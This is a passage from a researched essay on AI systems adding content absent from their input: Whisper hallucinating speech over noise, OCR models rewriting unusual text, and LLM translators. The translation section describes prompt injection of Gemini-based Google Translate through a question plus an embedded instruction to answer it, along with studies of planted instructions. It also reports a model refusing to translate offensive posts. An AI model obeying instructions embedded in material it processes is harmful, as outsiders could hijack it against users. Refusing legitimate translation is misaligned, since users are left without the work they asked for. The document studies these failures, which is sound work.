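Aparin and colleagues left Whisper's parameters unchanged and altered the encoder's output while the model ran. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a much longer list in which only a few entries are active. For the small version of Whisper, the list has 6,144 entries, with 50 active at a time. Each entry is meant to correspond to one recognizable feature of the sound. They trained a classifier to find the entries that best predicted hallucinations, then shifted 25 of them in the small model and 10 in large-v3. The hallucination rate fell from 72.63% to 14.11% in the small model and from 86.88% to 27.33% in large-v3.

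This result suggests that the decoder's language prior may not be the only cause of hallucinations. The encoder writes no text, but the numbers it computes help to separate the noises that will produce hallucinations from those that will not. But the repair also raised large-v3's character error rate on two sets of Chinese recordings from about 10% to between 60% and 66%. Aparin and colleagues think this is probably because the autoencoder's training data included no Chinese speech.

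Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala worked on the decoder instead. They recorded its internal state for noises that led to hallucinations and for noises that correctly led to nothing, and calculated the main directions in which the two sets of states differed. Their program then removes that part of the state during transcription:

h′ = h − α(hBᵀ)B

Here h is the decoder's state as a list of numbers, the rows of B are the directions, and α sets the strength. At α = 1 the program removes all of the part of h that lies along those directions. The no-speech probability then rises on noise, so Whisper's own filter removes more of the text.

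This reduced the rate from 31.31% to 2.44%, averaged over three sizes of Whisper and three sets of noises. However, large-v3 then rejected 10.5% of clearly read speech clips as silence. A gated version makes the change only when a first pass suggests that speech may be absent. With this version, the average rate on noise was 3.74%, and large-v3 wrongly rejected 2.86% of the clear clips. The medium model still rejected 9.97% of a harder set of speech clips.

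The table below shows results for large-v3 before and after each of the three repairs. The tests used different audio and scoring, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Source | Repair | Noise clips with text, before and after | Word error rate on clear speech, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Retrain three heads | 99.97%, 15.51% | 2.12%, 2.19% |
| Aparin and colleagues | Shift ten encoder features | 86.88%, 27.33% | 2.11%, 3.70% |
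| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | Gated projection | 47.23%, 4.09% | 4.06%, 6.17% |

A simpler remedy is to put a separate voice detector in front of Whisper and delete the stretches without speech. In one test by Barański and colleagues, a good detector cut detected hallucinations from 21.3% to 0.2%. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala found that a version of Whisper with a detector wrote text for 5.24% of their noises, slightly more than with gated projection, and rejected none of the real speech. However, Wang and colleagues cite a result in which a popular detector classified only 61% of environmental sound clips correctly.

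### Is this an ordinary defect?

One could reasonably treat Whisper's invented words as a bug that engineers are removing, since researchers have traced much of the fault to a few components and modest changes remove most of it. The fault also seems to be an error of quality in the sense that matters for the safety argument, because "Thanks for watching" doesn't favour any outcome and nobody planted it in the recording. It doesn't contradict Drexler's prediction that a system will lack abilities far from its task, since writing subtitles is very close to Whisper's task.

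A model can write less over noise simply by writing less in general. Zolkepli compared five versions of Whisper, including two that other developers had fine-tuned for Malay on data that included non-speech audio. The version that wrote words for the fewest non-speech sounds did so for 9.3% of them, against 89.9% for large-v3. But when a speaker actually said a phrase that Whisper tends to hallucinate, that version transcribed it only 41.1% of the time, against 69.8% for large-v3. It also returned nothing for 58% of clips in which a speaker repeated a word or phrase.

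Training on noise paired with empty transcripts raises the model's prior probability of an empty transcript, but it doesn't necessarily make the model better at telling a hiss from a quiet voice. By Bayes' rule, the higher prior makes the model less likely to write "thanks for watching" over a hiss, but also less likely to write it when someone says it softly.

Zolkepli trained models on both kinds of example, pairing noise with empty transcripts and adding 22,845 synthetic recordings of a voice saying the suspect phrases. The recordings usually reduced invented speech without making the model miss more real speech. Across 33 pairs of otherwise identical training runs, adding them reduced the words written over real voice-free audio in 31 pairs and improved recovery of spoken phrases in 32. The best model wrote words for one of 42 clips of room noise, compared with 26 for large-v3, and recovered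 82.7% of the spoken phrases.

Even this model wrote words for 47.8% of a set of real recordings that contain no voice. The set is deliberately hard because it was drawn from recordings on which a model had already failed, and large-v3 wrote words for 99.9% of it. The average character error rate across 58 languages also rose, from 0.305 to 0.398. The repairs therefore support the view that this is an engineering problem, but none has solved it without making something else worse.

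Another option is to replace Whisper. Many newer recognizers pass the sound to a full language model that developers first trained on text alone. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* found that the effect of this on hallucinations depended on the design. In its test with partly masked audio, which covered about 26,000 recordings, Whisper large-v3 added 10,365 words that nobody had said. Among the recognizers that use language models, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B added 1,353, and two Granite systems added 7,689 and 10,187. The Granite systems compress the sound much more before it reaches the language model, which may leave less evidence to correct the language model's predictions. The recognizers were also trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't show that compression caused the difference.

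The same study shows that a larger model can add more words than a smaller one. On ordinary recordings of Indian-accented English, large-v3 added words equal to 9.62% of those spoken, compared with 1.53% for the smaller medium version. All five recognizers with language models stayed below 3.1%.

General-purpose models that accept audio can also invent speech. In one example, *HalluAudio* (2026) asked about a dozen models what the speaker says in a recording with no intelligible speech. GPT-4o-Audio-Preview produced a sentence about rising tuition costs, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote "She asked if I had seen the movie", and MiMo-Audio answered "Thank you for watching!" Only Step-Audio-2-Mini correctly reported white noise. A single recording can't establish a failure rate, and the question implied that somebody had spoken.

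The Decoder's *OpenAI releases new models for its Realtime API* quotes OpenAI's claim that a December 2025 version of gpt-4o-mini-transcribe produces 89% fewer hallucinations than whisper-1, the company's hosted version of Whisper. But a user on OpenAI's forum, in *Transcription model gpt-4o-mini-transcribe prompt leakage*, describes a different fault in that line of models. During long pauses with background noise, the model often wrote out the last sentence of its prompt. If this single report is right, the inserted text came from the developer's instructions, not from memorized subtitles.

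OpenAI now directs developers to a newer model, GPT-Transcribe. The company will shut down whisper-1 on February 26, 2027, according to its *Speech to text*, but this won't affect copies of Whisper that people run on their own machines. Zolkepli also argues that recognizers trained on Whisper's transcripts, like Whisper itself, write words when nobody spoke, because their developers filter out the hallucinated transcripts, which leaves almost no examples where the right answer is to write nothing. Zolkepli did not test those recognizers, and Wang and colleagues cite evidence that one of them, Distil-Whisper, hallucinates less than Whisper on long recordings.

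## Reading documents: unlikely text replaced by likely text

Whisper's invented words tend to appear where a recording contains little or no speech. Models that read documents make a similar mistake on blurred or damaged pages, but some also change words in clear print.

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns an image of a page into text. A survey of the field, *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), defines it as faithful transcription, meaning that the output should contain all the text visible in the image and nothing that the image does not support. OCR is therefore fully input-bound, so if a stain hides a word, the correct output leaves a gap.

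### Two ways to read a page

A traditional recognizer reads a line of print in thin slices. Sabir, Rawls and Natarajan (2018), in *Implicit Language Model in LSTM for OCR*, built one that scales each line to a height of 30 pixels and moves along it two pixels at a time. For each slice, a neural network assigns a probability to every character in its alphabet and to a "blank". A program then merges repeated characters and deletes the blanks, so that "blank, c, c, blank, a, a, t" becomes "cat". Some speech recognizers also use this method, called CTC. The recognizer can output only characters from its alphabet, and no more characters than there are slices.

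Even this design learns a small language prior, because the network uses neighbouring slices. When Sabir and colleagues shuffled the letters of English sentences, the share of wrong characters rose from 0.5% to 2.9% in one typeface, but only from 2.4% to 2.6% in another. Further tests suggested the network used about five characters of context, which is enough to learn common letter combinations but not much more.

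A vision-language model has a far stronger prior. *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (Liu, Shu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, in which an encoder divides the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a visual token. The language model receives these tokens together with its instruction, as in the speech recognizers built on language models.

The language model therefore works from the encoder's numbers, which may hold less detail than the page. Suppose the page contains "prbolem". If the numbers fit "problem" almost as well, the model outputs "problem", because its prior gives the more common string a much higher probability. The vocabulary may add to this effect, since a common word is often a single token while a misspelling takes several, and the model could return to a more familiar spelling at each one.

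Liu and colleagues produced this error by editing photographs of signs. When they changed "PULL" to "PULLa" and "MOTEL" to "MMOTEL", the models still gave the original words. On their collection of isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare strings, GPT-4o scored 45.3 out of 100 and people scored 96.8. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones vary widely.

Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, tested 15 systems on 1,455 pages of English, Chinese and Korean. They changed about 5% of the characters and rendered the pages in sharp, legible type. In one version they shuffled the letters inside some words but kept the first and last in place, so "standard" became "sdanartd". They counted how often a system wrote the original word instead of the scrambled one in the image.

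On the English pages, the traditional recognizers restored none of the scrambled words. Gemini-2.5-Flash restored 1.65% of them, Qwen3.5-4B restored 27.35%, and olmOCR-2-7B restored 58.63%. But Gemini-3-Flash also restored none, so not all vision-language models have this fault. Scrambling some words could also cause errors on the others. Qwen3-VL-4B made 7.3 times as many errors on the untouched words of a scrambled page as it made on a clean page.

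Lee and colleagues attribute the differences to the strength of each system's language prior. They assumed that general-purpose models have the strongest priors and that models specialized for OCR have weaker ones. But the restoration rates of Gemini-3-Flash, a general-purpose model, and olmOCR-2-7B, a specialist that its developers trained further on documents, do not follow that order. A probe of Qwen3-VL-4B more directly supports the idea that models rely on their priors when the evidence is weak. The model restored a scrambled word only when its internal representation of that word stayed close to its representation of the original. It restored up to 10% of words with four to six letters and none with more than eight.

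The result for olmOCR-2-7B complicates Drexler's claim that optimization focuses a system on its task. Ordinary documents contain few misspellings, so a model that writes the expected word will nearly always score well in training. Optimization may therefore strengthen this tendency, which causes errors on unusual pages.

### Ancient Greek and Arabic editions

Karamolegkou and colleagues, at the French research institute Inria, compared five vision-language models with two traditional text recognizers, Tesseract and Kraken. They tested them on 90 pages from 30 printed editions of Ancient Greek and 140 pages from 15 Arabic books. Both are hard for machines to read because the Greek has many accents and the Arabic letters join up and change shape depending on the letters next to them.

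Neither family had consistently better average accuracy. Kraken had the lowest error rate in both languages, tied with LightOnOCR-1B in Greek, but Kraken's developers had trained it on similar books. Tesseract, trained mainly on synthetic or modern print, did worse than most of the vision-language models in Greek and worse than all of them in Arabic.

To test whether the systems would copy implausible text, the researchers typeset new pages and scrambled the text. Changing the order of the words had little effect, raising the median error of the vision-language models by at most 0.62 percentage points in Greek and 1.65 in Arabic. In the most severe test, the researchers redistributed all the letters of a sentence among its words, keeping each word's length. In Greek, this raised error by 12.61 to 42.45 points for the vision-language models, compared with 2.79 to 6.05 for the traditional recognizers.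 In Arabic, it raised error by 10.55 to 26.24 points, compared with 2.53 to 5.65.

The table shows the median percentage of wrong characters on the real scans and the median rise, in percentage points, when the researchers scrambled the letters of the typeset pages.

| System | Greek scans | Arabic scans | Rise in Greek | Rise in Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraken (traditional) | 4.1 | 3.1 | 2.79 | 2.53 |
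| Tesseract (traditional) | 7.5 | 24.6 | 6.05 | 5.65 |
| LightOnOCR-1B | 4.1 | 15.4 | 12.61 | 14.26 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 6.7 | 20.8 | 12.62 | 23.56 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 6.4 | 10.5 | 17.09 | 11.32 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.1 | 11.3 | 16.85 | 10.55 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 8.0 | 17.6 | 42.45 | 26.24 |

On the real scans, when a vision-language model got the letters of an Arabic word wrong, it wrote another real word 44.5% of the time, compared with 21.9% for Kraken and 34.3% for Tesseract. A proofreader who looks for non-words would miss those errors.

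Only the vision-language models fell into repetition, wrote formatting code or put Latin letters into lines of Arabic. These failures were rare. Repetition, for example, affected between 0.1% and 1.5% of each model's Arabic lines. But an open-ended decoder has no natural stopping point once it starts to repeat itself. LightOnOCR-1B repeated itself on 49 Arabic lines, where the errors averaged nearly 69 times the length of the correct text. A traditional recognizer cannot run on like this because its slices limit the length of its output.

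### How much of this is the language prior?

The scrambling test does not prove that the models were replacing strange text with familiar text, because a model could misread scrambled text without turning it into anything plausible. Karamolegkou and colleagues warn that the models may simply be more sensitive to unfamiliar sequences of letters. The restoration counts from Lee and colleagues are less open to this objection, because a random misreading of "sdanartd" would hardly ever produce "standard".

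The Inria group looked for the prior more directly, by measuring how much the image raised each token's log probability. In Greek, when olmOCR-2-7B wrote a wrong word, the median gain was 0.17, so the image made the token only about 1.2 times as probable. When it wrote the right letter with the wrong accent, the median gain was 1.40, which made the token about four times as probable. Qwen3-VL-8B showed the opposite pattern, with a median gain of 1.97 for wrong words and 1.30 for wrong accents. Qwen3-VL-2B showed no clear difference.

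In Arabic, wrong words had a lower median gain than small letter errors in all three models that the researchers could test this way. But the median for olmOCR-2-7B's wrong words was still 3.53, which means the image made the median wrong word about 34 times as probable. Many of these errors look more like misreadings that the prior then turned into real words than like guesses made without the page.

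Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, varied the amount of visual evidence instead. They studied DeepSeek-OCR, which compresses a page into as few as 64 visual tokens to save computation on long documents. They tested it on 112 English pages at several levels of compression, replacing some words with absurd ones of similar shape, such as "Squeaker" for "Speaker". The replacements lowered precision (roughly, the share of the output that matches the page) from 88.0% to 76.8% at the highest compression, but only from 97.9% to 97.3% at a setting with more visual tokens. The model relied on the meaning of the text mainly when it had little visual evidence, as the account of prior and evidence predicts.

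DeepSeek-OCR's precision fell much further on pages of random letters, to 19.8% at the highest compression and 61.7% at the more detailed setting. PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional system, fell only from 94.4% to 89.5%. DeepSeek-OCR also read "ayreadl" as "already" and "eepetadr", a scrambled "repeated", as "expected".

Liang and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that most of the model's accuracy at high compression comes from "linguistic hallucination, not visual recognition". Using context to read an ordinary page correctly is not hallucination, and random strings in mixed capitals are harder to read in any case. The larger version of MonkeyOCR also still reached 80.0%, so not every vision-language model collapsed. The results on very long pages, where the visual tokens could no longer hold the text, are more worrying. At about 3,000 tokens of text, the model began its transcript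 of a story about an old phonograph with a sentence about the growth of the Internet. At 8,000, it wrote, "The following text is a placeholder for an image."

### Attempts at repair

Karamolegkou and colleagues tried several repairs that need no further training. The simplest was to forbid every token outside the target script, which can rule out the wrong alphabet but make the text in the right one much worse. In Greek, it raised the median error by 12.0 to 74.7 points. One reason may be that the models have few Greek tokens. Qwen3-VL-2B was left with 769, compared with 4,197 for Arabic. In Arabic, the restriction changed the error of four models by less than 0.2 points, but DeepSeek-OCR's error rose by 79.2 points, although it kept about the same proportion of its vocabulary as the others.

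Two other methods, M3ID and VCD, strengthen the influence of the image. M3ID gives extra weight to tokens with a high gain. It lowered the two Qwen models' error in Greek by 1.06 and 1.73 points but raised it in Arabic by 7.76 and 2.91 points. VCD measures the gain against a noisy copy of the image instead of no image. It lowered the same models' error in Arabic by 2.95 and 0.50 points and made no clear difference in Greek.

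The researchers also had a language model correct the finished transcripts without access to the page. In Greek, this improved the transcripts from four of the seven systems, with Tesseract gaining the most. In Arabic, it made the transcripts from six of the seven worse, including Kraken, whose median error rose by 4.50 points. Without the page, the model can only rely on its prior expectations about which text is likely. It can often restore a damaged common word, but it cannot tell an error from an unusual word that the recognizer read correctly.

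### Low error rates and invented names

*When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) shows why an average error rate can mislead. CER, the character error rate, is the number of character edits needed to correct a transcript, divided by the length of the true text. The researchers ran 17 systems on 175 documents from an archive of Uruguay's 1973–1985 military dictatorship. Most were typewritten reports that survive as poor microfilm scans. Investigators of human rights abuses still use the archive.

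The best vision-language models had much lower median error than the traditional systems. Qwen 3.6, with its reasoning mode on, got 1.72% of characters wrong on the median document, while DocTR, the best traditional system, got 5.74% wrong. But Qwen's mean error was slightly higher, at 11.17% compared with 10.23% for DocTR, because Qwen occasionally failed badly.

When the researchers read the transcripts, they found errors that are not visible in either average. Models added names to lists of people, even where the print was clear. They also replaced one person or country with another, usually in legible passages, and the new sentence still read well. Swapping one six-letter surname for another could place the wrong person in a police report in this archive, but on a page of 2,000 characters it adds at most 0.3 percentage points to the error rate.

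The researchers told every model that accepted an instruction to preserve the original spelling, invent nothing and mark unreadable text as "ilegible". Some models corrected spelling anyway, though inconsistently. Qwen 3.6, for example, changed the misspelling "avejas" but left "permamentes". When a patch of film had no recoverable text, most of the models whose output the researchers show wrote plausible words instead of the marker. The words differed between models, which suggests that they came from the models' priors and not from faint traces on the film.

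Gardella and colleagues did not count these errors, so their study shows that they occur but not how often. The study bears on the premise that failures are only errors of quality, because the more accurate systems make errors that are harder to notice. Unlike many of DocTR's mistakes, a fluent substitution leaves no visible damage. Still, none of the examples suggests that the model has an aim. A model that replaces a rare surname with a common one is choosing the statistically likelier text, and Gemini-3-Flash's result on scrambled words suggests that better engineering can reduce at least some of these errors.

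### When the correct output is a gap

Developers can also train a model to leave out what it cannot read. *Seeing is Believing* introduced KIE-HVQA, a benchmark for this with 400 test images of documents such as identity cards, receipts and invoices. The researchers blurred or covered some characters and labelled each character as clear, damaged but recognizable, or unreadable. If the letters "ti" in "Beautiful" are unreadable, the correct answer leaves a space there. To score an answer, the researchers count the edits needed to turn it into the correct one, divide by the length of the longer text, and subtract the result from one. A model that fills in the whole word therefore gets about 0.78, even though it guessed the missing letters correctly.

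GPT-4o averaged 30.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 35.0%. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model, first on worked examples and then with rewards for handling all three kinds of character correctly. It averaged 58.1%, and its scores on ordinary reading tests hardly changed. But GPT-4o scored lower on clear characters (22.8%) than on unclear ones (36.1%), so guessing at hidden text cannot explain all of its poor result. The trained model had also practised the unusual answer format, and some of its training data came from the same collection of receipts as some of the test images.

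Models need the same restraint with unfamiliar scripts. *GlotOCR Bench* (2026) tested models on many scripts. Averaged over the scripts, the models wrote in the wrong script 68.4% of the time and returned nothing only 6.0% of the time.

### Wrong digits without a language model

A machine can alter a page without any language prior. In *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* (2013), the German computer scientist David Kriesel describes office copiers that changed numbers in scans even with character recognition switched off. The wrong digits looked as sharp as the rest. Kriesel noticed the fault on a construction plan, where the copy gave one room as about 22 square metres and a much larger room next to it as 14. In a table of costs, a 65 had become an 85.

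The cause was compression. To save space, the software cut the page into small pieces, grouped the pieces that looked alike, and stored one piece from each group to use in place of the others. If it grouped a small 6 with an 8 and stored the 8, the copy showed an 8 in both places. A lossless version of the method also stores the difference between each original piece and the one that replaces it, so the page can be restored exactly. Xerox's software appears to have left out that step.

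Injected content therefore doesn't prove that a system has a language prior, let alone anything like a motive. The copiers had a very narrow task, and an ordinary bug made them fail at it for eight years, in a product line of hundreds of thousands of machines. Xerox first said that its factory settings were safe, then confirmed that the fault could occur at every compression setting. The patch it released in August 2013 removed the pattern matching.

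The patch could not repair existing files, because they held no record of the original digits. Someone who doubts a transcript can compare it with the scan, but here the scan was wrong, and anyone who had thrown away the paper had nothing to check it against. In March 2015, Germany's federal office for information security banned the image format, JBIG2, for archival use, although Kriesel points out that the fault was in how Xerox had compressed the images, not in the format.

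## Translation: text in the input taken as an instruction

Translation systems invented text long before they could follow instructions. In July 2018 the magazine Motherboard reported that Google Translate, when given the word "dog" repeated many times and told that it was Maori, returned a warning about the Doomsday Clock and the return of Jesus. Experts the magazine consulted suspected that the system had learned Maori partly from religious texts. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Lee, Firat and colleagues, 2018) showed that adding one stray token to a sentence could make a translation system write something unrelated to it. In both cases the system stopped following the source and instead produced text that was likely in the target language.

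Translators built on general-purpose language models can also fail by answering a question instead of translating it. For example, the input "What is the capital of France?" makes the answer "Paris" far more probable than it would otherwise be, so "Paris" would score well on the measure of grounding described earlier. It is still injected content, because it appears nowhere in the input.

### Why a translator may obey the text it translates

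Suppose a French letter ends "Répondez en anglais, s'il vous plaît." The correct translation is "Please reply in English." To produce it, a model has to represent the sentence as a request for a reply, and the same knowledge lets it comply. Developers fine-tune instruction-following models on many examples of requests followed by suitable responses, so a request in the prompt also makes a response more likely.

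A human translator knows that a letter is addressed to somebody else, but a language model has no fixed way to tell the material from the instruction, because it receives both as one sequence. The survey *Bridging the Linguistic Divide* (2025) describes this arrangement for translation, and speech recognizers built on language models use it too.

Databases had a similar weakness when websites built commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, because a visitor could type a command and the database would run it. Engineers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that language models can have an equally complete fix. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* explains that a model makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions and only predicts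 the next token. Developers can put quotation marks or labels around the source text, but these are more tokens in the same sequence. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls them useful practice that creates no hard security boundary.

Some researchers have tried to build the boundary between instructions and material into the network. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and a word normally gets the same embedding whether it belongs to the instruction or to the material. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the embeddings of the material, so the same word has a different embedding in each role. Models with this change separated instructions from material better, even without training aimed at safety, though they still have to learn what the rotation means.

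Most people who use a model as a translator simply ask it to translate any instructions in the text and not follow them. For example, *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to translate English prompts, many of which asked for code or pictures, into Persian and Chinese. The model was told that it was a translation engine, that it should return only the translated prompt, and that it should translate such requests and not carry them out.

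A single token can determine whether the model translates an instruction or follows it. For example, a text may contain a question followed by an instruction to answer it. After translating the question correctly, the model might assign a probability of 0.5 to the first token of the instruction's translation and 0.5 to the first token of an answer. If the software samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, the same text can produce a faithful translation on one attempt and an answer on the next.

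### Google Translate in February 2026

Google began moving its text translation to Gemini, its family of general-purpose models, on December 12, 2025. Yao (2025) gave idioms as the main reason in *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*. A word-for-word translation of "stealing my thunder" makes no sense in Spanish, and the new system instead used a Spanish phrase meaning to steal all the limelight. The change started in the United States and India, for translation between English and nearly 20 languages.

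About two months later, a Tumblr user called Argumate posted screenshots of Google Translate answering questions. The user had typed a question in Chinese, followed by an English instruction to answer it. The output contained the question in English, followed by an answer in place of the instruction.

A LessWrong post, *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model behaviors behind task-specific fine-tuning* (2026), describes an attempt to repeat Argumate's tests on February 7, using Firefox on Windows with a connection routed through Chicago. All of them worked again except one that asked for an opinion of Google's founders, which the system refused to give. When asked whether it thought it was conscious, the system answered "(Yes)" on about half the attempts and otherwise translated normally. It also added two and two, named the capital of France and described the Tiananmen Square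 protests of 1989. When asked what it was, it wrote "I am a large language model, trained by Google."

The method worked only with certain languages and wording, so the system did not follow every instruction in its input. The method succeeded on questions in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic and French when the target language was English, but not when translating from English into another language. The system simply translated instructions written in French, German or Japanese, and English instructions that said the same thing in different words. The post's author suggests that the effective wording may have resembled something in Google's training examples, or may just have happened to suit the model's probabilities.

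Other people got mixed results. Several readers of the post could not reproduce the behaviour, and one who tried the mobile site in Chrome on an Android phone got only translations. Another got an answer in desktop Firefox, but when the browser identified itself as a phone, the instruction came back as text. A reader who gathered reports from several sites put the success rate at about half on desktop computers and zero on phones. Google was probably sending users to different translators, which might also explain some of the variation in the original tests. One reader who could not reproduce the behaviour translated "large language model" into French and back, got "tall language model", and guessed that an older, smaller translator had produced it.

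Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) reported on February 9 that the replies appeared only in the new Advanced mode, and that users could avoid them by switching to Classic. Android Central's *Google Translate’s latest upgrade surprised everyone by turning into a chatbot* also found Classic mode unaffected. The two modes make a useful comparison because they do the same job in the same product, but only Advanced is built on Gemini.

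It is less clear how Google restricted Gemini to translation. The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words* notes that the exact model is not public and that the system's statements about it are unreliable. The title of the LessWrong post refers to fine-tuning, but the text adds "or whatever Google did instead". The case shows that telling a model to translate is not always enough to keep it to that task. If Google fine-tuned the model on translations, the case also shows that such training is not always enough.

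Google does not appear to have announced a fix, and neither Android site had received a comment from the company. On February 26, Sheets (2026), a product manager at Google, announced an "ask" button for follow-up questions about a translation, so Google Translate now answers questions by design, though separately from the translation. In September, 石井 (2026) found the Android app in Japan offering the same choice between an Advanced and a Classic model (*日本！Gemini統合「Google 翻訳」展開拡大【Android】*, on the Japanese blog Jetstream). *Google Translate Just Got Faster on iPhone With Gemini 4* (Blake, 2026) reports that live speech translation moved to Gemini 4 in December. These changes don't show whether the text translator would still answer an embedded question.

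The people in these tests were tricking a translator they were using themselves, which does little harm if the answer is "Paris". It would be more serious if someone planted an instruction in a web page or document that other people translate, because they would read the planted text as if it were part of the original. The LessWrong post raises this possibility, but its author did not test website or document translation. If it works there, the error would be more than a quality problem, because an outsider could cause it at will.

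### Two readings of "Yes, I am conscious"

The answers about consciousness drew the most attention. The LessWrong post attributes them to missing training. Companies train chatbots to say that they are only AI systems without feelings, but a translator may never have had that training. On this reading, the answers show what a model without it writes by default, which is that it is conscious and longs to be loved.

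One reader of the post offered a simpler explanation, that the model was writing an example of what a reply to each question might look like. Further answers in the same discussion fit this well. The system's answers described a regular job and time with family and friends. They gave its occupation as teacher on some attempts and translator on others. It answered that it was happy when asked if it was happy, and that it was sad when asked if it was sad. When asked for the colour of its hair, it produced a template, "My hair is [insert hair color here]". It also answered that it did not speak French, and then correctly answered a question in French.

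On both readings, the model's training text, which people wrote, makes "yes" a likely answer to a question about having feelings. They differ on whether that answer is evidence of anything about the model. If the answers revealed a self-description that chatbot training normally hides, one would expect that self-description to be consistent and not to include trousers.

The post gives most weight to a different answer. Asked whether it knew who it was, and told that it could say it was unsure, the system repeatedly wrote "(I'm not sure)". This shows that it was not answering "yes" to everything, but the question had supplied the answer. The idea of missing training also rests on a guess about how Google built the system, and two answers are evidence against it. The system named its maker and declined to discuss the maker's founders, so it had probably had some of a chatbot's training. The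 second reading explains more of the answers and assumes less, though neither reading could establish whether the system has experiences.

### Do larger models obey more?

Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024) measured this kind of failure before Google changed its translator, in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection*. They made German, French, Romanian and Russian versions of 817 English factual questions. They then asked six families of models to translate the questions, first as they stood and then with an added opening that told the model to answer instead of translating. The families, including GPT-3 and Llama 2, are now several generations old.

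The usual score, BLEU, counts how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human reference. For a question about which films Australia still bans for being offensive, a good translation scored 23, while an output that answered the question scored 39 because it happened to repeat more of the reference's words. The researchers therefore counted the outputs that ended in a question mark. This measure also makes errors, since a model that copied an English question passed, and one that printed nonsense failed along with those that gave an answer.

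Larger models sometimes translated less accurately when the input contained a planted instruction. When the original GPT-3 and InstructGPT models translated from English into German or French, accuracy peaked at the second or third of four sizes and then fell sharply at the largest, 175 billion parameters. Larger models follow instructions better, including ones they should not follow. But two later OpenAI models of about the same size reversed the trend. Llama 2 models also became less accurate with size when given only an instruction to translate, but adding one example of a correct translation to the prompt prevented this.

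The source language had a more consistent effect. The table shows the share of outputs that ended in a question mark, averaged over the models.

| Language paired with English | Plain question, into English | Plain question, from English | Planted instruction, into English | Planted instruction, from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 90.4% | 73.1% | 62.9% | 48.6% |
| French | 92.6% | 73.9% | 73.4% | 54.5% |
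| Romanian | 90.8% | 74.6% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Russian | 90.3% | 70.8% | 75.6% | 50.5% |

Models were more likely to do something other than translate when the source text was in English, even when it contained no planted instruction. Two of the model families translated only from English, which could distort the comparison, but neither was included in the Russian tests, where the gap was widest. Sun and Miceli-Barone think English causes more of these failures because the models were trained on far more English than any other language, so questions in English distract them more. If they are right, training a model on more text in a language makes it better at translating that language but also more easily distracted by questions in it.

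Google's translator fits this pattern only in part. As expected, English instructions diverted it from translating but French ones did not. However, it was not diverted when the whole text was in English, the condition in which the older models did worst.

*A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation* (Miceli-Barone and Sun, 2024) extended the test to every language pair in that year's WMT, an annual competition for translation systems, and added other forms of attack. Most later figures concern a related but milder fault, in which nobody plants an instruction but the model still writes something other than a translation. *FilBench* (2025), a set of tests in Filipino, classified 100 of GPT-4o's failures at generating text. In 47% the model wrote too much, in 34% it followed the instruction poorly, for example by translating into the wrong language, and 19% were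 hallucinations. *ChiKhaPo* (2025) found that models told to translate a sentence often supplied background on its subject. *Prompting LLMs* (2025) reports that adding an instruction to output only the translation substantially reduced such explanations but did not eliminate them.

Models also sometimes refuse to translate. In *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026), Claude and GPT-4o sometimes returned an apology instead, almost always for Dinka, Nigerian Fulfulde or Kanuri. Some of these replies included a statement that the model did not know the language well enough. This is more useful to a person reading the output than an invented translation, but a program that stores every output would save the apology as the translation.

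Other refusals result from the text's content rather than the model's competence. Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025), in *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, had LLaMA-3.1-8B translate social media posts, and it refused some that it classed as offensive or harmful. On one French collection it refused 3% of requests, rising to 8% when the researchers added detailed guidelines, probably because these included an instruction to keep the swearing. The model responds as though the user were asking it to produce offensive material, when the user wants to know what an existing text says.

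### What training for one task leaves in place

These general models were translating because someone asked them to. Drexler's argument was about optimization, so models that developers have trained for one task are better evidence. A speech recognizer from October 2026 shows what can remain in a model after such training.

In *DirectSpeech2LLM*, Yadav, Sitaram and colleagues (2026) connected a speech encoder to an existing language model and trained the system only to transcribe English, using 960 hours of recorded audiobooks. They adjusted the encoder but left the language model's parameters unchanged. The system transcribed well. They also tested it on two tasks that its speech training had not included. When told to translate the speech into German, it scored 19.97 BLEU, about the same as the 19.88 that the same language model scored from a written transcript. It identified the speaker's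 emotion from four choices 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

The reverse also happened. Speech systems trained only to transcribe often keep transcribing when someone asks for a translation, which is the failure the researchers had set out to fix. Yadav and colleagues show that the focus Drexler predicted from such training was shallow in their system, which could still translate. Their encoder marks stretches that match no text as "blank", and the program averages these into one extra list of numbers at the start of the sequence. With this list at the start, the system's BLEU score for German was 5.80. The score rose to 19.97 when the researchers deleted the list and to 19.80 when they moved it to the end. The system had apparently learned to treat an item at the start of the sequence as a signal to transcribe.

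Removing the blank item occasionally caused the opposite mistake, in which the system translated a speaker's words after the researchers told it to repeat them. An audiobook line beginning "oh papa" came out in Portuguese, although nobody had mentioned that language. These errors disappeared when the researchers ran the system the way they had trained it, so the restriction was weaker when conditions differed from training.

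The language model's parameters never changed, so it was certain to keep its abilities, and the experiment cannot show what happens when training alters the whole model. Qwen3-ASR, the specialized recognizer that Kuang and colleagues found responding to spoken instructions, is closer to that case.

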